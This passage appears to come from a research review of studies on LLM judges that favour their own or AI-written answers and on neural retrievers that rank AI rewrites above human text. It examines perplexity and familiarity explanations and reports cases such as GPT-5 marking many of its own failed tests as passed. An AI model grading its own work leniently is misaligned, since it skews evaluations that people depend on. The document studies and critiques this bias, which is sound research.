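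GPT-4's bias score was 0.520, but it picked its own answer only slightly more often than the voters did, in 90% of these pairs compared with 88%. The score is high partly because GPT-4 usually won. Suppose its answer really is better in 95% of pairs, and that voters and GPT-4 each pick the worse answer 8% of the time, independently and regardless of who wrote it. GPT-4 would then agree with 91.6% of the votes for its own answers and 39.7% of the votes for its rivals' answers. Its bias score, the difference between those rates, would be 0.52 even though it has no bias.

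We can't tell from the score whether GPT-4 was biased. The same arithmetic gives a score of −0.52 for a judge whose own answers are worse in 95% of pairs, which may be why some of the weaker chatbots seemed to underrate their own answers.

### Sorting the pairs by perplexity

Wataoka and colleagues then tested familiarity directly. They calculated the judge's perplexity for each answer, given the user's question, and grouped the answer pairs by their difference in perplexity. Within each group, they compared how often the judge chose answer A with how often people did. Human readers may also like predictable answers, so this comparison tests whether judges respond to predictability more strongly than people do.

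Four of the six judges in this analysis showed this pattern: both sizes of Vicuna, Koala 13B and a chatbot called oasst-pythia-12b. It was weak or absent in the other two, Dolly and StableLM.

The team next separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs written entirely by other models. At the same perplexity difference, the judges chose the more predictable answer about equally often in both groups, again except for Dolly and StableLM. Every judge's own answers were also more predictable to it, on average, than other models' answers. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference is mainly a side effect of a preference for familiar text.

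The biggest gap in this argument is that the team couldn't obtain GPT-4's perplexities, so the judge with the highest bias score is missing from the analysis meant to explain the bias. As a substitute, they tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also responded to perplexity more strongly than people did. But the dataset had no human votes on answers by these models, so they couldn't compare a judge's own text with other text.

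One of their GPT-4 examples also suggests a different cause. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave the list, while GPT-4 first explained that as a language model it couldn't see physical objects. The voter and GPT-3.5 preferred the direct answer, and GPT-4 preferred its own. The team suggests that advanced models may judge answers by how well those answers follow the model's own policies, such as stating premises before answering. If so, GPT-4 and the voter disagreed about what makes a good answer, although an answer that follows GPT-4's policies is probably also predictable to GPT-4.

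The comparison with people has the same weakness as the human baseline of Laurito and colleagues, because careless or inconsistent votes pull the human rate towards 50%. A consistent judge could therefore look more sensitive to perplexity than the voters, even if predictability affected its choices no more than a typical voter's.

### Passing one's own failed tests

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested familiarity on newer models with a different kind of judging. In rubric-based evaluation, the judge reads an answer and decides whether it meets specific criteria, such as "no commas". The team used twelve models as both writers and judges on three benchmarks:

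- IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check.
- LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and the team used 5,685 software tests as criteria.
- HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people. Many are subjective, so the team used a majority vote of five models as the standard.

Their measure covers only criteria that an answer fails. It compares how often a judge wrongly passes its own failures with how often it passes the failures of unrelated models:

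$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that the judge passes}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient towards both. The lower figure excludes models from the judge's own family, so that family preference doesn't distort it.

GPT-5 had the most extreme ratio, about 20. Its programs failed 337 tests on LiveCodeBench, and as a judge it marked 128 of those (38%) as passed, compared with only 1.9% of the tests that unrelated models failed. A strong programmer's bugs may be harder to spot, so the team also compared programs that were about equally hard for all twelve judges. GPT-5's ratio remained between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups, and in the easiest group, it marked none of its own failures as passed.

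Most ratios were much smaller. On HealthBench, GPT-5's was 1.54, and Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.71, which means Llama 4 Maverick graded its own output more strictly than that of other models. These differences can still affect a ranking. After adjusting for its general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself a HealthBench score 4.6 points (out of 100) higher than the majority vote did.

Replacing single judges with a vote of five helped on LiveCodeBench, where the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from about 20 to 4.2. In a separate comparison on IFEval, judges showed stronger self-preference when comparing two answers than when checking criteria.

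To find out what drives the effect, Pombal and colleagues recalculated the ratio for answers of different lengths and perplexities, and for answers that judges did or didn't identify as their own. The table shows the main results, with length figures for all twelve judges and the other figures for the nine open-weight judges.

| Answers included | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
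| Lowest-perplexity quarter | 0.94 | 1.48 | 1.03 |
| Shortest quarter | 1.07 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Longest quarter | 1.02 | 5.32 | 1.10 |
| Judge identified its own answer | 1.16 | 1.88 | 1.01 |
| Judge didn't identify its own answer | 1.09 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

To test the role of perplexity, Pombal and colleagues sorted each judge's own answers and all other answers into four groups by how predictable they were to that judge. If familiarity explained self-preference, the ratio should be about 1 within each group. In the most predictable group, it was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61) and 1.03 on HealthBench (1.01 to 1.06). They take this as evidence that controlling for perplexity doesn't eliminate the bias. The other three groups provide little evidence because few of a judge's own answers were unpredictable enough to fall into them.

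These figures are weaker evidence against familiarity than they appear. With twelve writers, the most predictable quarter of the answers contains as many as three models wrote. A judge's own answers are probably the most predictable in that quarter, so they may still have been more predictable than the answers they were compared with.

The benchmarks also differ in how much self-preference the judges showed before matching on perplexity. On HealthBench, the nine judges' ratios average 0.99, so there was no overall self-preference for perplexity to explain. On IFEval they average 1.11, and the ratio in the most predictable group is 0.94, which is roughly what the familiarity hypothesis predicts. Only LiveCodeBench clearly contradicts the hypothesis. The ratios there average about 1.8, and the interval around 1.48 is too wide to show whether matching on perplexity reduced the effect.

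LiveCodeBench is also an unusual test of a judge's preferences, because the judge has to work out whether a program will run correctly. As with Mahbub and Feng's reading questions, the judge may simply repeat its own mistake, regardless of how predictable the code is.

Length and identification were more clearly linked to self-preference. On LiveCodeBench the ratio was 0.90 for a judge's shortest programs and 5.32 for its longest, perhaps because long programs are harder to check. Judges were also much more lenient towards programs they identified as their own. But a judge may identify a program by the approach it usually takes to a problem, which may include its usual mistakes. It would then overlook those mistakes without favouring itself.

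### Answers in two languages

If judges favour familiar text, they should also favour answers in the languages they know best. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested whether perplexity could explain such a preference. They used multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages, and asked seven models to choose between a right and a wrong answer. In part of the study, one answer was in English and the other in another language. Most judges leaned towards English, even though they were instructed to ignore the language.

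None of the judges had written the answers, so self-preference could not affect this study's test of familiarity. A short answer from a dataset can have high perplexity just because its phrasing differs from a judge's own replies. To account for this, the team had each judge answer the question freely, then used GPT-4.1 to rewrite the dataset's answers in that judge's style. They measured perplexity only on the tokens that carried the substance of the answer.

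The detailed results are for M-Prometheus-14B, a model built to judge text in many languages. When it compared English and Chinese answers, its preference correlated with the perplexity difference at about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences (the square of the correlation). At the same perplexity difference, the model also favoured an English answer more when the alternative was in Chinese than when both were in English.

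Zhou and colleagues then fitted two regressions, one that predicted the preference from perplexity alone and one that also included the language:

$$\text{preference} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta\ln(\text{perplexity}) + \text{language term}$$

Adding the language improved the predictions most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and only a little for Chinese. Unfamiliar wording therefore doesn't seem to be the whole reason judges disfavour Yoruba answers.

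The size of the remaining effect is uncertain. The team warns that its perplexities are noisy, and noise in one variable can make its effect look like the effect of another. Perplexity is also an average per token, and models often split Yoruba words into more pieces than English words. Once a model has read the first piece of a word, the rest may be easy to predict, so two answers with equal perplexity may not be equally familiar to the model.

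### Good writing can be predictable too

Low perplexity can correlate with high scores even if the judge is unbiased. Clear writing prepares the reader for what comes next, and correct grammar and a coherent plot make a text easier to predict. A judge that rewarded only these qualities would still give low-perplexity text higher scores.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* found signs of this in people. Human ratings of 200 short stories fell slightly as perplexity rose, with correlations of −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration. The model judge's scores for all eleven qualities also fell as perplexity rose. These qualities included surprise, although one might expect surprising stories to be harder to predict.

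A model can strongly prefer AI text for reasons other than familiarity. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with stories by other models. People preferred the reasoning models' stories 55.2% of the time, and the model judge preferred them 98.3% of the time. But these stories had higher perplexity under Llama 3.1 70B, one of the judges, so a preference for predictable text should have favored the other models' stories.

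Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rated one another's selections without being told which model had made them. Each model's choices were distinctive enough that a simple program could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

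Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. The team then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

The judges' self-preference disappeared when everyone used the same sentences. This fits the version of the familiarity hypothesis in which judges like predictable wording, but not the version in which they like any choice they would have made themselves.

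Researchers can hold quality fixed by showing the same text to several judges, because its predictability can vary between judges while its quality stays the same. *One Bias After Another* (2026) defines a suitable measure, which subtracts a text's average predictability under a panel of other models from its predictability under one model. A plain sentence that every model predicts easily scores near zero, while text in one model's particular style scores high for that model.

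Even if adjusting for perplexity shrank a model's preference, familiarity might not be the cause. Training affects both how predictable a text is to a model and how highly the model rates it, so a model trained on concise answers may find them more predictable and also rate them as better.

### An attempt at the decisive experiment

A decisive experiment would use pairs of texts on the same subject, equal in length and quality, with one easier for the judge to predict. If the judge chose the more predictable one more often, neither quality nor authorship could explain the choice.

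When Mahbub and Feng replaced some words in models' answers with synonyms, human raters saw no loss of quality, and judges favoured their own answers less. However, the swaps probably made the text both less predictable and harder to recognise, so they can't show whether judges favour their own answers because the text is familiar or because they recognise it as their own.

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tried to build suitable pairs of stories. They first asked, more broadly, whether the training that turns a raw model into an assistant also makes it prefer predictable writing. They followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through several stages of training. Models from every stage wrote very short stories and judged stories by the other family.

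The training made the writing more predictable. After the first stage of training, the average perplexity of Zephyr's text, measured by an outside model, fell from about 8.2 to 4.9, and that of OLMo-2's text fell from about 6.8 to 5.7. The judges' preferences changed much less. When the prompt asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point, although growth of about five points can't be ruled out for the pairs that differed most.

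Each pair contained stories from two different training stages, so a judge that seemed to reject stories for being predictable might have rejected them for something else about the later models' writing. To remove this problem, Nik Khah and Bahreini tried three ways to make the fully trained Zephyr model write less predictable stories of the same quality.

First, the researchers asked the model for improbable stories. These had about 3% lower perplexity than ordinary ones. The researchers suspect the model used melodramatic elements, such as apocalypses and hidden rooms, which other models predict easily.

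Next, they raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often. This roughly doubled the perplexity but damaged the stories. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, hasn't existed for centuries. The two researchers rated four of these stories and four ordinary ones for coherence, without knowing which were which. The high-temperature stories got 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5, while the ordinary ones all got 5.

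Finally, the researchers looked for pairs of ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. Perplexity differed by only about 19% on average, and when they read the four pairs with the widest gaps, two of the less predictable stories scored 1 and 2 for coherence.

Neither of the methods that raised perplexity met the quality standard the researchers had set in advance, so they never showed the pairs to a judge. When they read eight of the pairs, they preferred the more predictable story in six. A judge that did the same might have been biased towards familiar text, or it might have chosen that story because the other made less sense. The researchers suggest trying again with a stronger writing model, or with human-written stories that people have already rated for quality. No 2026 study appears to have completed the experiment.

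## Search systems that rank AI-written passages higher

Nik Khah and Bahreini couldn't produce pairs of stories that differed in predictability but were equally good. Search researchers have an easier task, because a search system is supposed to rank passages by relevance, and two passages with the same meaning are equally relevant to a query even if one is better written. They can have a language model rewrite a human-written passage, put both versions in the same collection, and see which one the system ranks higher.

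### How neural retrieval works

A neural retriever is a small language model that turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its meaning. It does this for the query and for every passage. The relevance score of a passage is the dot product of the two vectors:

$$\text{score}(q, d) = \sum_i q_i d_i$$

where q_i and d_i are the i-th numbers in the vectors for the query and the passage. The system then ranks the passages by score.

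Developers usually start with a model such as Google's BERT, which has learned to fill in missing words. They then fine-tune it on queries for which people have marked relevant passages. For each query, training raises the score of a marked passage (the positive) and lowers the scores of some other passages (the negatives). The most widely used training set is MS MARCO, a large collection of web-search questions.

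Position effects and self-preference complicate experiments with judges but not with retrievers, which score each passage separately and write nothing. Retrievers can still show AI-for-AI preference by ranking AI-written passages above human-written passages with the same meaning, which search researchers call source bias.

### The first report

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "source bias" in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They paired each human text in two collections, SciFact (scientific abstracts that support or contradict a claim) and NQ320K (passages that answer real questions), with a rewrite by Llama 2.

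Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, later reproduced the main result. For 15.3% of SciFact claims, a retriever called ANCE put a relevant human abstract first, and for 24.7% it put a relevant AI rewrite first. (For the other 60%, the top result was irrelevant.) The usual measure of source bias compares two such figures, H for human text and A for AI text:

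$$\text{Relative } \Delta = \frac{H - A}{\tfrac{1}{2}(H + A)} \times 100\%$$

ANCE scores −47% on a scale from −200% to 200%, where negative values mean the retriever favours AI text. All four retrievers in the reproduction had negative values on both collections.

Dai and colleagues suggested that AI-written text is easier to match with a query because its meaning is more focused and less noisy. If so, "bias" may be a harsh word for part of the effect, since searchers also benefit from focused passages.

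### The case for perplexity

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Perplexity-Trap* that retrievers overrate text with low perplexity. They drew a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The meanings of the query and the passage determine true relevance, which should determine the score. Perplexity depends on who wrote the passage and on its meaning, since a research paper is harder to predict than small talk. Wang and colleagues wanted to test the arrow from perplexity to the score.

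A simple correlation can't test it, because meaning affects both perplexity and relevance. The team therefore used the type of author as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the suspected cause without changing the other influences on the outcome. They ran a regression in two stages:

$$\text{perplexity} = \beta_1 S + \text{rest}, \qquad \text{score} = \beta_2 \,\widehat{\text{perplexity}} + \text{rest}$$

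S is 1 for an AI rewrite and 0 for a human passage. The first stage estimates how much an AI rewrite lowers perplexity. The second stage estimates how the score changes with the part of perplexity predicted by S.

The method assumes that the type of author affects perplexity, is unrelated to meaning, and affects the score only through perplexity. The first assumption clearly holds, and a blind check supports the second. Three annotators compared each of 360 pairs, and the majority judged the two versions equally relevant in 356 and chose the AI version in the other four.

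This last assumption is the weak one. Because S has only two values, the estimate reduces to a simple ratio:

$$\beta_2 = \frac{\text{average score of AI text} - \text{average score of human text}}{\text{average perplexity of AI text} - \text{average perplexity of human text}}$$

On DL19, a set of web-search questions, rewriting lowered the perplexity measure by about 0.44, and the estimated effect on a BERT retriever's scores was −7.80 points per unit of that measure. Together, these figures mean the rewrites scored about 3.4 points higher. The regression attributes the whole increase to perplexity, and would do so even if the retriever had responded to something else that changed in the rewriting, such as length or word choice. The estimate is therefore the effect perplexity would have if it were the only cause.

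Even on that assumption, the results are mixed. Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of perplexity for six retrievers on each of three collections. Sixteen of the 18 estimates were negative, as they had predicted, and ten of those were statistically significant. Nine of the ten came from DL19 and the biomedical collection TREC-COVID, and one came from SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers. On TREC-COVID, two retrievers strongly favoured AI text in their top three results, although their estimated perplexity effects were slightly positive.

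A second experiment is more convincing because it compares only text from the same model, so the type of author can't explain the result. Llama 2 rewrote the same passages at six sampling temperatures. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text (lower perplexity), which the retriever ANCE scored higher. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was stronger than −0.8 on all three collections. But the correlation is based on only a handful of averages, and temperature also affects word choice, so ANCE may have responded to something else that changed with perplexity.

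Wang and colleagues also offered a mathematical reason to expect the effect. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that the training signals for predicting missing words and for retrieval push a passage's vector in related directions. A change that makes the words easier to predict therefore tends to raise the relevance score. This would mean that retrievers with better language skills find more relevant passages but also have a stronger source bias. *Cocktail* (2024), a benchmark that adds AI rewrites to search collections, had already found this trade-off.

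Their proposed correction subtracts the estimated effect of perplexity from each score:

$$\text{corrected score} = \text{score} - \beta_2 \times \text{perplexity}$$

Since β₂ is normally negative, the correction raises the scores of passages that are hard to predict. The team estimated β₂ from only 128 training examples per retriever. On DL19, the correction changed the BERT retriever's bias from −24% to 6%, and the quality of its results rose slightly. On SCIDOCS, it turned ANCE's negligible bias of −2% into a 26% preference for human text. Most retrievers lost less than two points of ranking quality, but BERT lost almost eight on TREC-COVID.

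A successful correction doesn't confirm that low perplexity caused the bias. Human text usually has higher perplexity, so a bonus for perplexity helps it whatever the cause. Wang and colleagues also left open whether anyone should apply the correction. Doing so would protect the incentive to write, but users might prefer the AI version if it is more coherent.

### The preference changes with training

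All the retrievers in the original test had been fine-tuned on MS MARCO. Xion and Nejdl therefore tested four retrievers trained only on unlabelled or automatically generated data, and then versions of the same retrievers fine-tuned on MS MARCO. The table shows Relative Δ for the top result, in per cent.

| Retriever | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before | NQ320K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
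| Contriever | 20 | −26 | 18 | −23 |
| E5 | −117 | −38 | 51 | −17 |
| AugTriever TQGen+ | −11 | −76 | −96 | 7 |
| AugTriever Hybrid-All | 8 | −71 | −91 | −5 |

Before fine-tuning, the retrievers showed no common pattern, and Contriever ranked human text higher on both collections. After fine-tuning, seven of the eight values were negative, indicating a bias towards AI text. Xion and Nejdl conclude that source bias comes from training and isn't built into neural retrievers.

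They also write that fine-tuning on MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings towards AI text, but their numbers don't quite support this. In three of the eight cases, a very strong preference for AI text became weaker or disappeared. It would be more accurate to say that fine-tuning replaced a variety of preferences with a fairly common preference for AI text. Some of the percentages are also based on few queries. The −76% for AugTriever TQGen+, for example, comes from 9 human and 20 AI passages ranked first, out of 300 queries.

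Xion and Nejdl trained four retrievers on the human passages of NQ320K, and all four then favoured human text, with Contriever reaching 96%. When they trained the retrievers on AI rewrites of the same passages, three of the four favoured AI text, and Contriever's figure was −50%. Retrievers seem to learn the style of the passages they train on as well as the content, though training on human text from SciFact had no consistent effect.

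Perplexity alone can't explain these reversals, including Contriever's. Wang and colleagues measured perplexity with a standard BERT model, so a passage has the same perplexity before and after a retriever is fine-tuned. The perplexity explanation could still hold if fine-tuning changed how strongly the retriever responds to perplexity, or how predictable each passage is to it.

Xion and Nejdl tested the second possibility by measuring perplexity with the retriever itself. They attached BERT's word-prediction layer to each retriever, so that it could predict missing words again. For every query, they took the relevant human passage and its AI rewrite and checked whether the one with lower perplexity also got the higher relevance score. The Perplexity–Relevance Agreement rate is the share of pairs in which it did:

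$$\text{PRA} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the lower-perplexity passage scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The perplexity explanation predicts a rate well above the 50% that guessing would give. On SciFact, Contriever's rate was 42.2% before fine-tuning and 46.1% after fine-tuning on MS MARCO. The other combinations of retriever and collection also had rates close to or below 50%.

The 46.1% rate after fine-tuning is the stronger evidence against predictability as the explanation. Contriever favoured human text before fine-tuning, so a low rate there is unsurprising. After fine-tuning it favoured AI text, but it still showed no tendency to favour the passage it found more predictable.

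The measurement may be noisy, because BERT's prediction layer may fit a fine-tuned retriever poorly. Noise would push the rate towards 50% even if the retriever did respond to perplexity. However, Wang and colleagues had used the same combination and found that it still predicted words reasonably well, so a strong effect should still have been visible.

### Thirteen retrievers on fourteen collections

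Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, carried out a larger study in April. They used 14 collections from *Cocktail* and a measure that ignores relevance labels and looks only at who wrote the top five results. Each place in the ranking has a weight:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

The weights for the five places are 1, 0.63, 0.5, 0.43 and 0.39. The measure, ΔNDSR@5, is the human passages' share of the total weight minus the AI passages' share. If AI passages take the first two places and human passages the other three, the AI share is 0.55 and the human share is 0.45, which gives a score of about −0.11. A retriever that returned only AI text would score −1.

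The team compared three families of retrievers: models trained on human relevance labels, mainly from MS MARCO; general-purpose models trained on many kinds of text pairs, for search and other tasks; and unsupervised models trained without relevance labels.

| Family | Retrievers | Cases favouring AI text | Averages of individual retrievers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on relevance labels | 5 | 70 of 70 | −0.12 to −0.10 |
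| General-purpose | 5 | 29 of 70 | −0.07 to 0.20 |
| Unsupervised | 3 | 16 of 42 | −0.02 to 0.17 |

The difference is striking, although the families overlap. E5's training data included MS MARCO, but the model counts as general-purpose here and showed almost no preference on average.

To isolate the effect of relevance labels, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the three unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO. Contriever's average score over the 14 collections fell from 0.02 to −0.07, E5's from −0.02 to −0.11, and SimCSE's from 0.17 to −0.09. Scores moved towards AI text in 34 of the 42 combinations of retriever and collection. Most of the exceptions were again cases where the retriever had already favoured AI text and did so less after fine-tuning.

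Length explains part of the preference. The AI rewrites in *Cocktail* are mostly shorter than the originals, and some retrievers favour short passages. When another model, Qwen2.5 7B, wrote versions longer than the originals, the average preference of the five retrievers trained on relevance labels shrank from about −0.10 to −0.05 but didn't disappear. Some of that change may be due to the switch of model.

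### Why relevance labels might favour AI text

Huang and colleagues attribute the preference to the passages that people mark as relevant. In MS MARCO, these passages have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection and use slightly more specific words, perhaps because good answers tend to come from well-edited sources. AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. If a retriever learns in training to score polished text higher because polish helps it pick out relevant passages, it will also score AI text higher.

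The team found the same overlap in the retrievers' vectors. They subtracted the vector of each human passage from that of its AI rewrite. On average, the difference had a similar direction across collections, and this was also close to the direction from irrelevant to relevant passages in MS MARCO. The retrievers therefore represent "written by AI" and "relevant" in partly the same way.

The best evidence comes from changing the negatives. The researchers trained BERT retrievers on MS MARCO in several ways and measured their average preference over the 14 collections:

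| Negatives used in training | ΔNDSR@5 |
|---|---|
| Passages marked relevant to other questions | −0.023 |
| These, plus one similar passage from the whole collection | −0.097 |
| Only the similar passage from the whole collection | −0.109 |
| A similar passage, but only from those marked relevant to other questions | −0.023 |

When the negatives are also passages that people marked as relevant to something, they should be about as polished as the positives, so polish no longer helps the retriever tell them apart. The preference for AI text nearly disappeared in that condition. Using these negatives lowered search quality slightly, from 0.493 with the standard mix to between 0.475 and 0.478. The last row rules out the possibility that choosing similar and therefore difficult negatives causes the bias.

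In this account, perplexity is still one of the differences between relevant passages and the rest, though its role may be small. Across 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages, the correlation between perplexity and relevance score was between −0.02 and −0.03, so perplexity accounted for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Most of the variation in such a large sample comes from the topic, and a weak influence could still determine which of two versions of a passage ranks higher. However, Xion and Nejdl compared such versions and found no sign of this influence.

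Huang and colleagues also removed the AI-versus-human direction from the passage vectors. On five collections, this left 51% of the original preference, compared with 65% after the perplexity correction by Wang and colleagues. The result suggests that retrievers respond to more than perplexity, but it doesn't identify the other features, because the direction contains everything that usually changes when a model rewrites a passage.

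Huang and colleagues tested a retriever trained only on Natural Questions, the source of NQ320K, and it favoured AI text on all 14 collections, with an average of −0.26. This conflicts with the study by Xion and Nejdl, whose retrievers favoured human text after training on NQ320K. The studies used different retrievers and measures, and probably different negatives, which could matter a lot if the April explanation is right. Huang and colleagues call relevance labels a plausible contributor to source bias, but not its only cause.

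### Search by matching words

Older search systems don't use neural networks. A method such as BM25 scores a passage by the query words it contains, giving rare words more weight. Earlier studies had found that these systems favour human text, the opposite of source bias. A year before the April study, the same six researchers examined this in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They had Llama 3 rewrite the passages in eight collections and GPT-4 rewrite the queries.

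When people wrote the queries, four word-matching methods tended to rank human-written passages above AI-written ones in all 32 combinations of method and collection, though the difference was negligible in one. When GPT-4 wrote the queries, the human passages' advantage shrank in every combination and reversed in half of them. For BM25 on ANTIQUE, a collection of forum questions, the advantage fell from 0.37 to 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

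The team found that models often replace "important" with "significant". A search for "important side effects" would then match the word "important" in the human passage but not in the rewrite. If a model also rewords the query, the human passage may lose this advantage.

To test this more generally, the researchers measured how closely the word frequencies of the queries matched those of the human and AI passages. The difference between the two matches correlated strongly with the preference (0.93 to 0.96). They also tested answers that ChatGPT had written from scratch, and the human answers again ranked higher for human queries.

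The 2025 study also gives a reason for dropping the older measure of source bias, which counts only passages with relevance labels. In its constructed example, human passages take six of the first ten places, including the top two, but those two have no labels. The older measure shows a preference for AI text in this ranking. The choice of measure can therefore change which way a bias appears to run, especially in collections with few labels.

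### What carries over to judges

Retrievers show that a system can favour AI text without recognising its author or writing anything itself, if the texts people marked as good in training resemble AI text. Developers also train chat models on human ratings, so a chat model used as a judge could plausibly learn to reward polish in the same way. It would then have a general preference for AI text, like the one Żatuchin found, with little extra preference for its own. However, none of the retrieval studies tested generative judges, and the experiment with different negatives has no exact equivalent for them.

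The word-matching result suggests that if a model helped write the question or the marking criteria, an AI answer may fit them better just because the wording is similar. Repeating the comparison with human-written questions and criteria would show whether this affects the result.

The same standard of fairness doesn't easily apply to both retrievers and language-model judges. If only relevance counts, a retriever shouldn't rank a clear passage above a clumsy one with the same meaning, but a judge often has instructions to reward clarity. The size of the effect is also hard to carry over from one to the other, because neither a ranking nor a forced choice shows how strong a preference is.

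Generative models can also use AI text without choosing between authors. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) examined models that answer questions using documents retrieved by a search system. The models at first seemed to do better with documents that a language model had reworked. When the researchers compared versions that kept the same amount of the needed information, the type of author no longer predicted accuracy. The study measured accuracy, not preference, so a judge might still prefer the AI version of two equally useful documents.

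The retrieval evidence against perplexity also doesn't rule it out as an explanation for judges' preferences. A retriever compares human and AI passages that it didn't write, while a judge may read its own answer, which is especially predictable to it.

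## Questions with checkable answers

Search researchers can hold relevance fixed, but a language model acting as a judge usually compares answers that differ in content. These comparisons are easier to assess for questions in mathematics, programming and factual knowledge, because a program can check which answer is right.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used such questions to find out how often judges are right to pick themselves. (This is a different team from Chen and colleagues who compared judges with "gold" judges.)

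### Deserved and harmful choices

The team tested eleven judges from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The judges answered 500 maths problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (MMLU) and short Python programming tasks (MBPP+). Each judge then compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponent models, which ranged from the tiny Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders and could call a tie. If its two verdicts named different winners, the team recorded a tie.

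Strong models chose their own answers much more often than weak models did. On MATH500, Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own answer in 55.2% of pairs and Llama 3.1 8B in 12.4%. Strong models also solve more problems, so this difference doesn't show bias. On all three tasks, the correlation between a model's accuracy and how often it chose its own answer was about 0.8.

The team therefore looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was right, and calculated two figures:

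$$\text{deserved share} = \frac{\text{times the judge picked its own right answer}}{\text{times the judge picked its own answer}}$$

$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{times the judge picked its own wrong answer}}{\text{pairs in which its own answer was wrong}}$$

For Qwen 72B, the deserved share was 97.3% on MATH500, 85.1% on MBPP+ and 84.1% on MMLU. Chen and colleagues conclude from figures like these that strong models' preference for their own answers is mostly deserved.

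The deserved share is a weak test, though, because a model can score well on it without judging the answers. If a model has the right answer in 95 of 100 such pairs and always picks its own answer without reading the other, 95% of its choices are deserved.

The harmful rate measures how often a model picks its own answer when that answer is wrong. It is revealing because a model that always picked its own answer would have a rate of 100%. Qwen 72B had a harmful rate of 86.2% on MATH500, 73.5% on MMLU and 62.7% on MBPP+. Llama 3.2 3B had rates of 32.7%, 30.1% and 44.4% on the same benchmarks. The paper concludes that strong models are wrong less often, but are more likely to pick their own answer when they are wrong.

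The 86.2% figure is less reliable than it looks. It is an unweighted average over the seven opponents, and the rate against five of them was exactly 100%. That suggests there were very few pairs, since weak opponents seldom solve a maths problem that Qwen 72B gets wrong. Against the two stronger opponents, GPT-4o and Mistral Small, the rates were 53.3% and 50.0%.

Small judges' low harmful rates may also make them look better than they are. A judge that always picks the first answer contradicts itself when the order changes, so the team records a tie every time and its harmful rate is zero. Some of the published figures for small models are also inconsistent. On MATH500, Llama 3.2 3B picked its own answer over Llama 3.2 1B's in 17.2% of pairs, or 86 times. Its deserved share was 93.3%, which leaves at most five wrong choices, too few to produce the 52.2% harmful rate that the paper reports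 for the same pairing.

How often judges picked their own wrong answers over correct ones depended on the opponent more than one would expect if they simply favoured themselves. On MMLU, Qwen 72B picked its own wrong answer over a correct one by Llama 3.2 1B every time, but over a correct one by GPT-4o only 20.7% of the time. For Llama 3.3 70B the rates were 94.3% and 25.0%, and for Gemma 2 27B they were 87.9% and 23.7%. A very small model often picks the right option by luck and explains it badly, while GPT-4o usually gives sound reasons. The judges seem to have chosen by how convincing the explanation was, which misled them when a bad explanation ended in the right answer.

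### Reasoning before the verdict

In these tests the judge had to give its verdict immediately. Chen and colleagues also let five of the judges reason first, and tested five "reasoning models" as judges, which were versions of similar models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. The table shows the five judges' average harmful rate in each condition, in per cent.

| Task | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Reasoning models |
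|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50 | 29 | 22 |
| MMLU | 66 | 54 | 49 |
| MBPP+ | 52 | 32 | 11 |

Even short reasoning, of roughly 100 to 240 tokens on the maths problems, made a large difference. A judge that works through a problem again has a chance to notice its mistake. Factual questions require less working through, which may be why the improvement on MMLU was smaller.

The last column is harder to interpret because the reasoning models judged their own answers, which had different mistakes from those of the ordinary models. The comparison therefore mixes better judging with different wrong answers. The harmful rate also covers only pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong, so a judge that became more doubtful about everything would improve on this measure even if it also began to reject its own right answers.

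### Errors that have nothing to do with authorship

A judge that couldn't solve a problem will often struggle to recognise the solution, so it may choose the wrong one of two answers regardless of who wrote either one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), 2026) examined this.

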